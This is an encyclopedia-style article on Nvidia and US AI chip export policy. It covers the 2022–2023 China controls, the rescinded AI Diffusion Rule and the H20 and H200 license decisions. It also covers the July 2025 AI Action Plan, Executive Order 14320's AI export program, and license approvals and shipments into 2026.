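# Nvidia, the July 2025 AI Action Plan and the American AI export program

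## Nvidia and US chip export policy before July 2025

Nvidia, a company in Santa Clara, California, designs most of the world's AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Since 2022 the US government has restricted which of those chips Nvidia may sell abroad, and to whom. In July 2025 President Donald Trump's administration published "America's AI Action Plan" and ordered a federal program to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supported the change in policy, and the company stood to gain from it. However, promoting, licensing and selling an export are separate matters, and Nvidia had considerable trouble with licensing in the months before the plan.

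### What Nvidia sells

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993, and its first business was graphics for personal computers. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of small computing cores that work in parallel, so it can draw video game scenes quickly. Training a neural network also requires an enormous number of similar calculations done in parallel, so GPUs suit it too. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on Nvidia GPUs, won a well-known image recognition contest. Nvidia calls that win the "Big Bang" moment of AI in its annual report for investors, *Form 10-K* (2025).

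By 2025 Nvidia sold not only chips but also the networking equipment that joins tens of thousands of GPUs into what is in effect one computer, the scale the largest AI models need. Its newest generation of chips, Blackwell, had followed the Hopper generation, which included the H100 and H200. Business Standard's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* put Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips at more than 90 percent.

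Part of the reason is software. In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, a programming model that lets developers use a GPU for general computing as well as graphics. CUDA runs on all of Nvidia's GPUs, and hundreds of specialised software libraries are built on it. In its annual report, Nvidia counted more than 5.9 million developers using CUDA and its other tools, and more than half of its engineers work on software. A developer who has built on CUDA has to rework and retest code before moving to a rival's chips, so each new user makes the platform harder to leave. This is also why Nvidia cares about sales it cannot make. In its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* for early 2025, the company warned that if popular open-source models were developed on competitors' hardware, its platform could lose influence and customers.

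In the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $44.1 billion, including $39.1 billion from data centers. Customers with billing addresses outside the United States accounted for 53 percent of the total. Billing addresses are at best a rough guide to where the products went, because Singapore accounted for nearly 20 percent of the quarter's billing but Nvidia almost always shipped those goods elsewhere.

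### How an export license works

An export license is government permission to sell certain goods to a given country or buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It sorts sensitive goods into numbered classes, and it classifies AI chips using measurements such as total processing performance and "performance density", which relates a chip's performance to its size. The rules list the destinations for which each class needs a license.

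License requirements for advanced AI chips depend on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are shipped. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a chip needs a license if the company receiving it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under US arms embargo that includes China. A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the requirement by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary elsewhere. The rules also cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country.

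Under a license requirement, the seller applies to BIS, which can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. In practice, the requirement can amount to a ban. Nvidia told investors in early 2025, more than two years after the first controls, that it had never received a license to ship its restricted chips to China. Even with a license, the customer still has to want the chip, and the customer's own government has to tolerate the purchase.

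### From the China controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration first required licenses for sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia in August 2022. Broader controls followed in October. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes their aim as keeping advanced processing power from the Chinese military and surveillance agencies. In October 2023 the administration extended the license requirement to more chips, including the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had weakened for Chinese buyers, and to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

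Nvidia responded with the H20, a Hopper chip made less powerful to comply with the new limits. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, told analysts on Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company had designed the H20 for China, had sold it with the previous administration's approval, and had no other market for it. The lack of other buyers later cost Nvidia a lot of money.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration went well beyond China. BIS issued the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a license requirement for advanced AI chips worldwide and then relaxed it by country. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* sets out the three tiers:

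- Eighteen allies, including Japan, South Korea, France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, were exempt from the restrictions.
- About 120 other countries faced caps on how much they could import.
- Adversaries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could not buy at all.

The caps limited total processing power rather than the number of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* described an allocation of total processing performance for each country and a public dashboard showing how much of it licensed exports had used. Data center operators could apply for trusted status, and chips bought under that status would not count against the host country's allocation. To qualify, operators had to meet requirements on ownership, cybersecurity, supply chains and staff. Companies from nearly every country outside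 the China group could apply, but those from allied countries had access to a broader authorization.

Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order* reports that Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, defended the rule by arguing that it would protect against the national security risks of AI without stifling innovation. She also said it took account of allies' wish to share in the benefits. BIS was worried more specifically about the unchecked spread of the most advanced models and the largest clusters of chips.

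Nvidia objected immediately and in partisan terms. At least five days before Trump's inauguration, Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, published a statement calling the rule a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages, "drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". Finkle argued that the "anti-China" label disguised a rule that would control sales worldwide and weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. He praised the first Trump administration twice and looked forward to "a return to policies that strengthen American leadership".

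Some of this criticism was overstated. Finkle complained that the rule covered technology already common in gaming PCs, but the products Nvidia soon afterwards told investors needed a license worldwide were data center chips and one workstation card. Nvidia did not present that list as complete. The company still had reason to worry about its business, because the list included its core products, the H100, the H200 and the Blackwell chips, and most countries fell into the capped tier. Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, however, so the rule had not yet stopped any sales.

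### The H20 restriction of April 2025

The Trump administration dealt the first serious blow to Nvidia's sales in 2025. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a chatbot that startled American politicians, and the H20 was among the chips DeepSeek used. In February Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the H20. Chinese technology companies stocked up in anticipation. *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) relays a report that they bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year. Much of that was probably undelivered orders, because Nvidia recorded only $4.6 billion of H20 sales between late January and April 9.

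On April 9 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China and the other D:5 countries. The requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast a chip reads its memory) or interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips). Five days later the government added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes one group's allegation that this had already happened, with Tencent installing H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach of existing controls".

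Nvidia had no grace period to sell its H20 inventory, and nobody outside China wanted the chips. The company first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion, a figure that news reports repeated into July, but the actual charge was $4.5 billion because Nvidia managed to reuse some of the materials. The charge covered unsold inventory and commitments to suppliers, not lost revenue. Nvidia also reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s before the quarter ended, and it expected to lose another $8 billion in revenue the following quarter. It forecast total revenue of $45 billion for that quarter, so the restriction was reducing sales by roughly 15 percent from what they might otherwise have been.

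Nvidia still made $18.8 billion in net income in the quarter of the charge, and its revenue rose 69 percent from a year earlier. Huang's complaint in May was mainly about the future. He told analysts that the Chinese market, which the company valued at $50 billion, was "effectively closed to US industry" and that Nvidia could not weaken its Hopper chips any further to comply.

### The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule

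On May 13, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told enforcement staff not to apply it. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives reasons similar to Nvidia's, that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies with paperwork. The department also objected that the rule insulted dozens of countries by ranking them in a second tier.

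Despite the announcement, the rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally removed it in November 2026. BIS also promised a replacement without saying what it would contain. Nvidia warned investors in its quarterly report that the new rule might impose its own restrictions. Huang was more positive on the earnings call, describing the decision to drop the old rule as "really terrific". He had just joined Trump on a tour of the Middle East to announce large AI data center projects in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

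The withdrawal changed less than the celebration suggested, because the worldwide requirement it removed had never taken effect and the 2022 and 2023 controls remained. Nvidia's best chips still needed licenses for China and the Gulf states, and the April requirement for the H20 also stayed in place. On the same day, BIS issued guidance warning companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about the possible consequences of allowing American chips to be used to train Chinese AI models.

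### Huang, Trump and the July reversal

Huang had unusual access to the president during these months. He met Trump at the White House on January 31 (Lai, Hawkins and Wingrove, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Huang meets Trump at White House on Friday*). In early April he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, that cost $1 million a head. A photograph in Fortune (2025) shows the two men speaking at the White House on April 30, after the H20 restriction, and the Middle East tour followed in May. Huang returned to the White House on July 10, days before a trip to China. People familiar with that meeting declined to tell Bloomberg what was on the agenda (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang Meets With Trump Ahead of CEO's China Trip*, 2025).

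Late on July 14 Nvidia announced the reversal, saying that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the government "has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted". Nvidia was still filing the applications, so it had been promised licenses but did not yet have them. The announcement did not give the government's reason. Huang made a stronger claim in Beijing, where he told reporters that the government had approved the filing of licenses so that shipments could start (Kurtenbach, 2025, *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*).

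Two unnamed people familiar with the July meeting between Huang and Trump said that Huang argued for restarting sales, according to a New York Times report summarised by OODA Loop. Quartz's *Jensen Huang walked into the White House* adds that he reportedly made the same case to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Huang and Trump therefore probably discussed the H20. Whether their conversation changed the policy can only be inferred, mostly from the few days between the meeting and the announcement.

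Events in April are a reason for caution about timing of that sort. On April 9, Feng and Allyn reported, from two unnamed sources, that the White House had shelved its H20 restrictions after the Mar-a-Lago dinner. One source linked the change to Nvidia's promise of new investment in American data centers. But that same day, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license. Either the sources were mistaken or the White House changed course again within hours. Feng and Allyn also could not establish whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner.

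By July, other technology executives had also lobbied against the restriction, and some White House officials already favored a friendlier line toward global business. Huang played down his meeting with the president. "I don't think I changed his mind," he said, in remarks quoted by Windows Central, describing his job as informing the president about the technology industry. A chief executive who wants more favors has reason to be modest, so his remark is weak evidence. Huang's lobbying seems to have helped, though probably nobody outside the meeting can say how much.

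### The position on July 22, 2025

Just before the AI Action Plan, Nvidia could sell its best chips freely in the United States. With the Diffusion Rule shelved, it could also sell them to ordinary commercial buyers in allied countries such as Japan and France, and in much of the tier of countries whose purchases the rule would have capped. Buyers in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, also in the capped tier, could get Blackwell chips only if BIS granted a license, regardless of what Trump and Huang had announced in May.

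Nvidia still could not sell the H100, the H200 or Blackwell in China. The H20 had been promised but was not yet shipping. StratNews Global's *US Clears Nvidia Chip Exports To China After CEO Meets Trump* reported that the Commerce Department started issuing the licenses only in August. Huang had already cautioned that production would take time to build up again. Nvidia had also announced a new RTX PRO chip for China, aimed at smart factories and logistics, which it described as fully compliant with the controls.

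Nvidia's immediate request was for the H20 licenses, but it also sought a broader policy that treated the worldwide spread of American chips as a goal in itself. Huang told reporters in Washington that month that "every civil model should run best on the U.S. technology stack", meaning American hardware and the software built on it. He said this would encourage other nations to choose America. The administration had still not published a replacement for the rule it had withdrawn.

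## The AI Action Plan, the export order and Huang at the July 2025 summit

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published "America's AI Action Plan", and Trump signed an executive order to promote American AI exports. Both made the worldwide spread of American AI a goal of federal policy, as Huang had been asking. But the administration also committed in the plan to keeping advanced chips away from adversaries, and Huang wanted to sell to China.

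### What the plan contains

Trump had ordered the plan in January. David Sacks, a venture capitalist turned White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, produced it with fellow adviser Sriram Krishnan, according to Goldman's *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan is 28 pages long and makes more than 90 recommendations, nearly all of them tasks for federal agencies. The recommendations had no immediate legal effect, according to Baker McKenzie's *What the New White House AI Action Plan and Executive Order Mean*.

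The text, which Chiang reproduces online, has three "pillars". The first is about innovation, and much of it concerns removing regulations and getting businesses and government to use AI. The second covers data centers, chip factories and the electricity to run them. The third, on international diplomacy and security, covers both export promotion and export controls.

Nvidia had an interest in the second pillar because it sells the most expensive equipment in a data center. The administration proposed to spare many data center projects a full environmental review, speed up their permits and open federal land to them. It also wanted to stop power plants from closing early. At the summit that day, Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe builds data centers, described a site that would draw more than 1.2 gigawatts of power and hold 400,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to the transcript in Speak's *Winning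 the AI Race Part 3*. The plan also recommends that the "domestic AI computing stack" be built on American products, which would keep Chinese chips such as Huawei's out of American data centers.

On chip manufacturing, the administration mainly wanted to remove "extraneous policy requirements" from existing federal subsidies for chip factories. Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them, so it would benefit only indirectly, if more U.S. factories could make its chips.

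The AI Action Plan also called for leading American open models, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that such models could become global standards in parts of business and research, but left the decision to release a model to its developer. To help startups and academics, it proposed spot and forward markets for compute, like those for commodities, so that small buyers would not have to sign long contracts with large cloud companies. Nvidia benefits from open models because whoever downloads one needs hardware to run it, and that hardware is usually Nvidia's.

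### Exports for allies, denial for adversaries

The third pillar begins with exports. The administration wanted to offer the "full AI technology stack", from hardware to applications and standards, to all countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". It reasoned that countries unable to buy American systems would turn to America's rivals and come to depend on them. A commentary by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, contrasts this approach with the Biden administration's heavy reliance on restricting chip exports.

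The plan then turns to enforcement. Its authors called denying foreign adversaries access to advanced compute a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". They recommended several ways to make the existing controls harder to evade:

- The Commerce Department would work with intelligence officials to find out where buyers were diverting chips, and would check on end users more often in high-risk countries.
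- It would write new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, since the existing ones covered major systems but not many of their parts.
- Washington would press allies to adopt matching controls, and could use tariffs against those that sold adversaries what American companies could not.
- Agencies and industry would "explore" using location verification features on AI chips to check that the chips were not in "countries of concern".

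Selling to allies is compatible with denying chips to adversaries, as long as it is clear which chips are restricted. The enforcement recommendations don't name any chips or set a performance limit, which left room for argument about weaker chips such as the H20.

Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* identifies the lack of restrictions on renting chips through the cloud as another gap in the plan. A company could, for example, legally install a large cluster of Blackwell chips in Malaysia and rent it to organizations whose work the US government objects to. Location verification would not help, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be.

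### Executive Order 14320

Trump turned the export recommendation into an instruction the same day. The Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) has the full text of Executive Order 14320, which gave the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. Lutnick then had to invite proposals from consortia, groups of companies applying together. Each proposal had to offer a "full-stack" package with five layers:

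- hardware, including AI chips and servers, together with data storage, cloud services and networking
- data pipelines and labeling systems, which prepare the data that models learn from
- AI models and systems
- measures to keep those models and systems secure
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, education or agriculture

A consortium also had to name the countries or regional blocs it was targeting, explain who would build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help it wanted. Companies had to apply within 90 days of the public call, and the department would consider proposals as they came in.

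The Commerce Secretary selects proposals after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Each selected proposal becomes a "priority AI export package". The Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee of federal agencies chaired by the Secretary of State, then coordinates support for it. Its members can offer direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risks abroad, and pay for feasibility studies and technical assistance.

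However, the order came with no new money. The agencies have to work within existing law and whatever funds Congress has provided, and the order gives nobody a legal right to support. A selected consortium therefore gets priority for financing but is not guaranteed a loan.

Selection also does not replace an export license. Every proposal has to comply with US export controls, including guidance from BIS, so a consortium planning to install Blackwell chips in Saudi Arabia would still have needed the bureau's permission. The order does not limit the target countries to allies, although the White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), describes packages for "allies and partners worldwide". The order excludes adversaries mainly by requiring compliance with export controls.

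The order named no company, but its first layer favored Nvidia. Every package had to include AI chips, a market Nvidia dominated, and the same layer covered networking equipment, which Nvidia also sold. Many of the developers supplying the other layers had already built their products on Nvidia's CUDA software. A consortium had to describe how much of its hardware was made in the United States, but the order set no minimum. That suited Nvidia, whose most advanced chips came mainly from Taiwan.

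Nvidia's American rivals could use the program too. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) sells competing GPUs, while Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and rent them out through their clouds. Any of them could join a package that contained no Nvidia chips. Nvidia's advantage came from its market position and would shrink if that position weakened.

### "Winning the AI Race"

The administration celebrated the plan at a summit called "Winning the AI Race", in the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington. The hosts were the Hill and Valley Forum, a coalition of legislators and technology investors, and the *All-In* podcast, whose co-host Sacks had helped produce the plan. Executives at the summit praised the plan. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, called it "an excellent blueprint", Goldman reported.

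Huang spoke for about twenty minutes, much of it about jobs, factories and the falling cost of AI. When a host asked what advantages America had that other countries lacked, he answered, "America's unique advantage that no country could possibly have is President Trump." His explanation was mostly about energy. He said Trump had understood from his first day in office that AI needed energy, after years in which energy production had been "vilified", as Townhall quoted him. Huang argued that a country needed a lot of energy to manufacture things and produce AI, though it could live off services and intellectual property without much.

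The energy argument is reasonable, because data centers use enormous amounts of electricity and a shortage would limit how many chips Nvidia could sell at home. But it does little to show that America had a unique advantage. The AI Action Plan said that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid. Huang was praising a president who had considerable power over Nvidia's sales, and his compliment should probably be read with that in mind.

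When a host asked about Chinese AI, Huang called the release of DeepSeek's model "a great win for The United States", because it ran on American technology. He asked the hosts to imagine that it had run only on Huawei's chips, and said the same of Qwen and Kimi, two other leading Chinese open models. He said that computing platforms win by attracting developers, and that half of the world's developers are in China.

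The AI Action Plan aims to stop allies from becoming dependent on Chinese technology. Huang also wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology, which requires selling them chips they want to use. The plan's aim can be met without selling any chips to China.

Trump began his speech at 5:21 p.m., according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025). In Rev's transcript, *Trump AI Action Plan*, he recalled having wanted to break Nvidia up before he "learned the facts of life". He said he had never heard of the company or of Huang when someone told him that Huang had 100 percent of the market. Trump thought of creating "a little competition", but the same person, whom he did not name, told him that a rival would need at least ten years to catch up, even if Huang ran Nvidia incompetently from then on.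 Trump said he then got to know Huang.

The story got a lot of attention, partly because Nvidia had become the first company worth $4 trillion that month (Nolan, 2025, *Trump says he wanted to break up Nvidia*). It is poor evidence that the government ever planned an antitrust case, because Trump gave no date, mentioned no agency or legal grounds, and told it as a joke at his own expense. But it suggests that he had come to treat Nvidia's dominance as a national asset.

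Trump thanked Huang, saying that Nvidia had "committed $500 billion over the next four years". But Huang had said earlier in the day that "we" would "probably" produce about half a trillion dollars' worth of AI supercomputers in Arizona and Texas in that time. He was estimating the value of the goods produced, and a company can invest far less than that to produce them. Trump also said that he had repealed the AI Diffusion Rule "upon taking office", but the Commerce Department did not announce the rule's withdrawal until May.

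Trump then signed the export order, along with one to speed up data center permits and another against "woke" AI in federal purchasing. He promised the export order would make America an "AI export powerhouse".

In an interview on Fox News that day, Huang welcomed all three parts of the plan and said they would "fundamentally change" the country's position. When the host, Bret Baier, asked about his efforts to get the H20 back into China, Huang answered that America wins when its technology becomes the global standard, much as the world economy was built on the dollar. Baier also asked whether a Chinese company might copy the H20. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO says Trump's AI plan will 'fundamentally change' US' position* (2025) printed a reply in which Huang expressed confidence in American innovation but did not say whether copying was likely.

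### The plan and the H20

The government had promised Nvidia its H20 licenses nine days before the summit, and critics quickly compared that promise with the plan. A column in TechCentral called the reversal a "stunning U-turn" and credited Huang's lobbying. Lawmakers and former federal officials urged the Commerce Department to reconsider, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025). An Nvidia spokesperson replied that their criticisms were "misguided and inconsistent with the Administration's AI Action Plan".

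The critics had the stronger argument, at least on the plan's wording. The plan calls for spreading American technology to allies and partners, and it favors denying adversaries access to advanced compute. Nvidia's best reply would have been that the H20 was too weak to count as advanced. But the government had restricted the chip in April because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and nothing in the plan suggested that this risk had gone away.

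Other critics worried more about how the decision had come about. Fox Business' *Nvidia's chips to China* links the approval to trade talks in which Washington wanted access to Chinese rare earth minerals. The Korea Economic Institute's *Trump’s AI Action Plan Belies Contradictions Between Innovation and Security* warns that allies will doubt American export controls if Washington uses them as bargaining chips. This is a serious problem for the plan, which calls for allies to copy American controls, often at a cost to their own companies. An ally has little reason to give up sales to China if Washington might trade away the same restriction a few months later.

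Huang's strategy also might not work. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the hope of keeping China dependent on American technology conflicts with China's determination to stop relying on the United States. If Beijing means to replace Nvidia's chips as soon as it can, selling H20s to China might only help Chinese AI companies in the meantime.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and a signatory of the plan, gave the administration's answer on July 30 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said Nvidia would need a license for any sale to China and that BIS would weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each application. Kharon quoted him as saying "we're not necessarily cutting everything off from China". *White House science director looks to ease fears over AI export policy* (LaRoss, 2025)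 reports that he also promised stronger enforcement and played down fears that exports would leave American buyers short of chips.

The point about licenses was correct but not very reassuring, since the government had already promised to grant them. Kratsios made a stronger argument when he said that controls need not be absolute. Selling China weaker chips while withholding the best ones can be a coherent policy, but it requires a clear distinction between the two, which the plan did not define.

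### The dispute over location verification

Export controls are hard to enforce once a chip has legally left the United States, because a buyer can resell it to someone in China and BIS may never find out. Location verification is meant to make such resales harder. One proposed method is for the chip to exchange coded messages with a server whose location is known. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the two. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, for example, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server.

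Members of both parties had introduced bills to require similar verification. After the plan came out, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said he was "encouraged" that it aligned closely with their Chip Security Act. A spokesperson for Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, called verification an important tool for keeping American technology away from the Chinese Communist Party. Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) noted that neither the bills nor the plan settled how the technology would work or what it would cost.

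Nvidia published its objection, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, about two weeks later. It mainly opposed "kill switches", built-in controls that would let someone disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge or consent. Nvidia argued that such a control would be a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", because an attacker who discovered it could shut down hospital scanners or air traffic systems. It compared the idea to the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip that had a backdoor for the US government and was found by researchers to have serious flaws.

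Nvidia was also writing for readers in Beijing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company published the post in both English and Chinese, just after Chinese regulators had summoned it over suspected "tracking and positioning" features in the H20. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes the post to David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer. Nvidia had a commercial reason to reject hidden controls as firmly as possible, since Chinese customers would be reluctant to buy chips that might send information to Washington, but that does not make its security argument wrong.

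But the argument is much stronger against kill switches than against location checks. The post never mentions location verification by name, and the plan doesn't propose disabling chips remotely. A chip that reveals roughly where it is gives an attacker far less than one that can be switched off remotely. Foster and Cotton's office commented before Nvidia's post, so they were not replying to it, but their case depended on finding smuggled chips, not shutting them down. Interconnect similarly expected verification to help clarify disputes over how much smuggling was going on.

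Nvidia left some room for compromise. It said it supported open software for monitoring and diagnosing GPUs, as long as the customer knew about it and consented, and it distinguished optional features like "find my phone" from controls wired into a chip. Smugglers would not consent, so a location check could catch them only if it were hard for a chip's owner to turn off, or if the government treated a chip that stopped reporting as suspicious. The administration had only asked agencies to explore location checks with industry, and had set no deadline.

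## GTC Washington and the opening of chip sales to China and the Gulf

By August 2025 the government had promised Nvidia its H20 licenses, and it wanted a share of the revenue in return. That month Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed AI chip sales in China. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two possible legal obstacles. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a federal statute forbids BIS from charging fees to consider or issue export licenses.

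Nvidia soon had almost no revenue from China to share. Although Washington had reopened the market, Chinese authorities, who had already questioned the company about the H20's security, discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. Nvidia said its data center chip sales to China were essentially nil in the quarter to late October, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025), and it expected no change in the next quarter.

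### Nvidia goes to Washington

Nvidia usually holds GTC, its developer conference, in San Jose, but from October 27 to 29, 2025, it held one in Washington, close to the officials who decide what it may export. Huang told reporters he had come "only just to inform and to be in service of the president", according to Axios' *Trump looms large over Nvidia conference*. Trump was in Asia at the time. Huang, with Energy Secretary Chris Wright beside him, praised Trump's energy policies and said the president always called at 10:30 at night.

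Huang again argued that the world should build its AI on American technology, adding that policies such as the export program should aim to capture 80 percent of the global AI market. That would probably be hard without China. He departed from the administration's line on immigration, saying that the United States had to remain a place where people like him wanted to study and build a career.

Reporters also asked Huang whether the revenue-sharing deal was constitutional. He replied that the government would first have to write a regulation allowing Nvidia to pay, and that "until then, we don't really have to confront it". More than two months after the agreement, Nvidia still had no legal means of paying.

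Some announcements at GTC were much firmer than others. Nvidia agreed to buy $1 billion of new shares in Nokia, the Finnish maker of telecoms equipment, at a fixed price. It also announced a partnership with the Energy Department to build seven AI supercomputers, the largest of which was to have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. Wright said the department would get some existing computing power the following week, but most of the machines still had to be built.

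Huang also said that Blackwell chips were in full production in Arizona. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, was carrying out one important step there, making the Blackwell wafers. It still relied on Taiwan for the advanced packaging that turns a wafer into finished AI chips.

The largest figure was Huang's statement that Nvidia could see about $500 billion in sales of Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, through the end of 2026. This October total was partly a forecast, since it included chips Nvidia had already shipped as well as orders and expected orders that customers could still change. It was separate from the half trillion dollars' worth of American-made supercomputers he had mentioned in July.

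Three weeks later Kress, the chief financial officer, told investors that Nvidia could win orders beyond the $500 billion, according to the brokerage feed Longport. She cited new agreements with Saudi Arabia and the AI company Anthropic. Nvidia later reported total revenue of nearly $178 billion for the two quarters to July 2026, so Huang's forecast looks reasonable in hindsight. The company grew that fast with hardly any data center sales to China.

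### From Blackwell to the H200

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea the day after GTC ended. He had suggested that they might discuss Blackwell. Afterwards he said they had talked about Chinese purchases of American chips but not about Blackwell, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced a compromise that would let Nvidia sell the full-strength H200, the most powerful chip of the older Hopper generation, to approved customers in China, with the United States taking a 25 percent cut. By the measure BIS uses, the H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. Seven months earlier, Huang had complained that he could not weaken Hopper any further to satisfy the rules.

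BIS carried out the decision in January. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse applications to sell such chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) replaced that presumption with a case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips below two ceilings, which the Bureau of Industry and Security set at 21,000 for total processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fit under both, while Blackwell remains off limits. Sellers also had to meet several conditions:

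- Exports could not reduce the supply of chips available to American customers.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed 50 percent of its US volume, according to Stocktwits' *US Updates License Review For Advanced Computing*.
- The Chinese buyer had to have export compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the product's performance and security.

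News reports described the government's 25 percent variously as a share of sales, proceeds or profits. In practice it was a tariff on chips entering the United States, as Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia would bring the chips into the United States, pay the tariff, and export them to China under a BIS license. This route seems designed to avoid the legal problems of the August deal, because the Constitution's ban on export taxes does not cover tariffs on imports. MeriTalk reported that Trump signed a proclamation securing the payment in the same week as the BIS rule.

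Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Many in Congress disagreed. At a hearing that week, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that the Chinese Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" if Nvidia sold it chips freely. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that neither the lawmakers nor their expert witnesses thought China was about to take the lead, but all warned that better chips would help its AI developers and its military.

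### Approvals, shipments and revenue

In November 2026 Mast published the license records, which are normally confidential. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved "more than 879,000", or about one in four. News reports put the number of approved Nvidia and AMD chips at 879,868.

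A large share of those chips were AMD's. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers:

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |
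| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |

These add up to 272,000 Nvidia chips and 300,000 AMD chips, with about 308,000 more for other buyers. Nvidia therefore accounted for at most about 580,000 of the total.

The records do not show that any of these chips reached China; the tables, dated May 11, 2026, mark the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". They do not cover later approvals, such as those for a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms, which Reuters reported in July. Also in July, Kessler told Congress that H200 shipments had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

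Beijing was the main obstacle by then. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November because China had not approved large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). China had let in some chips, and one source said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

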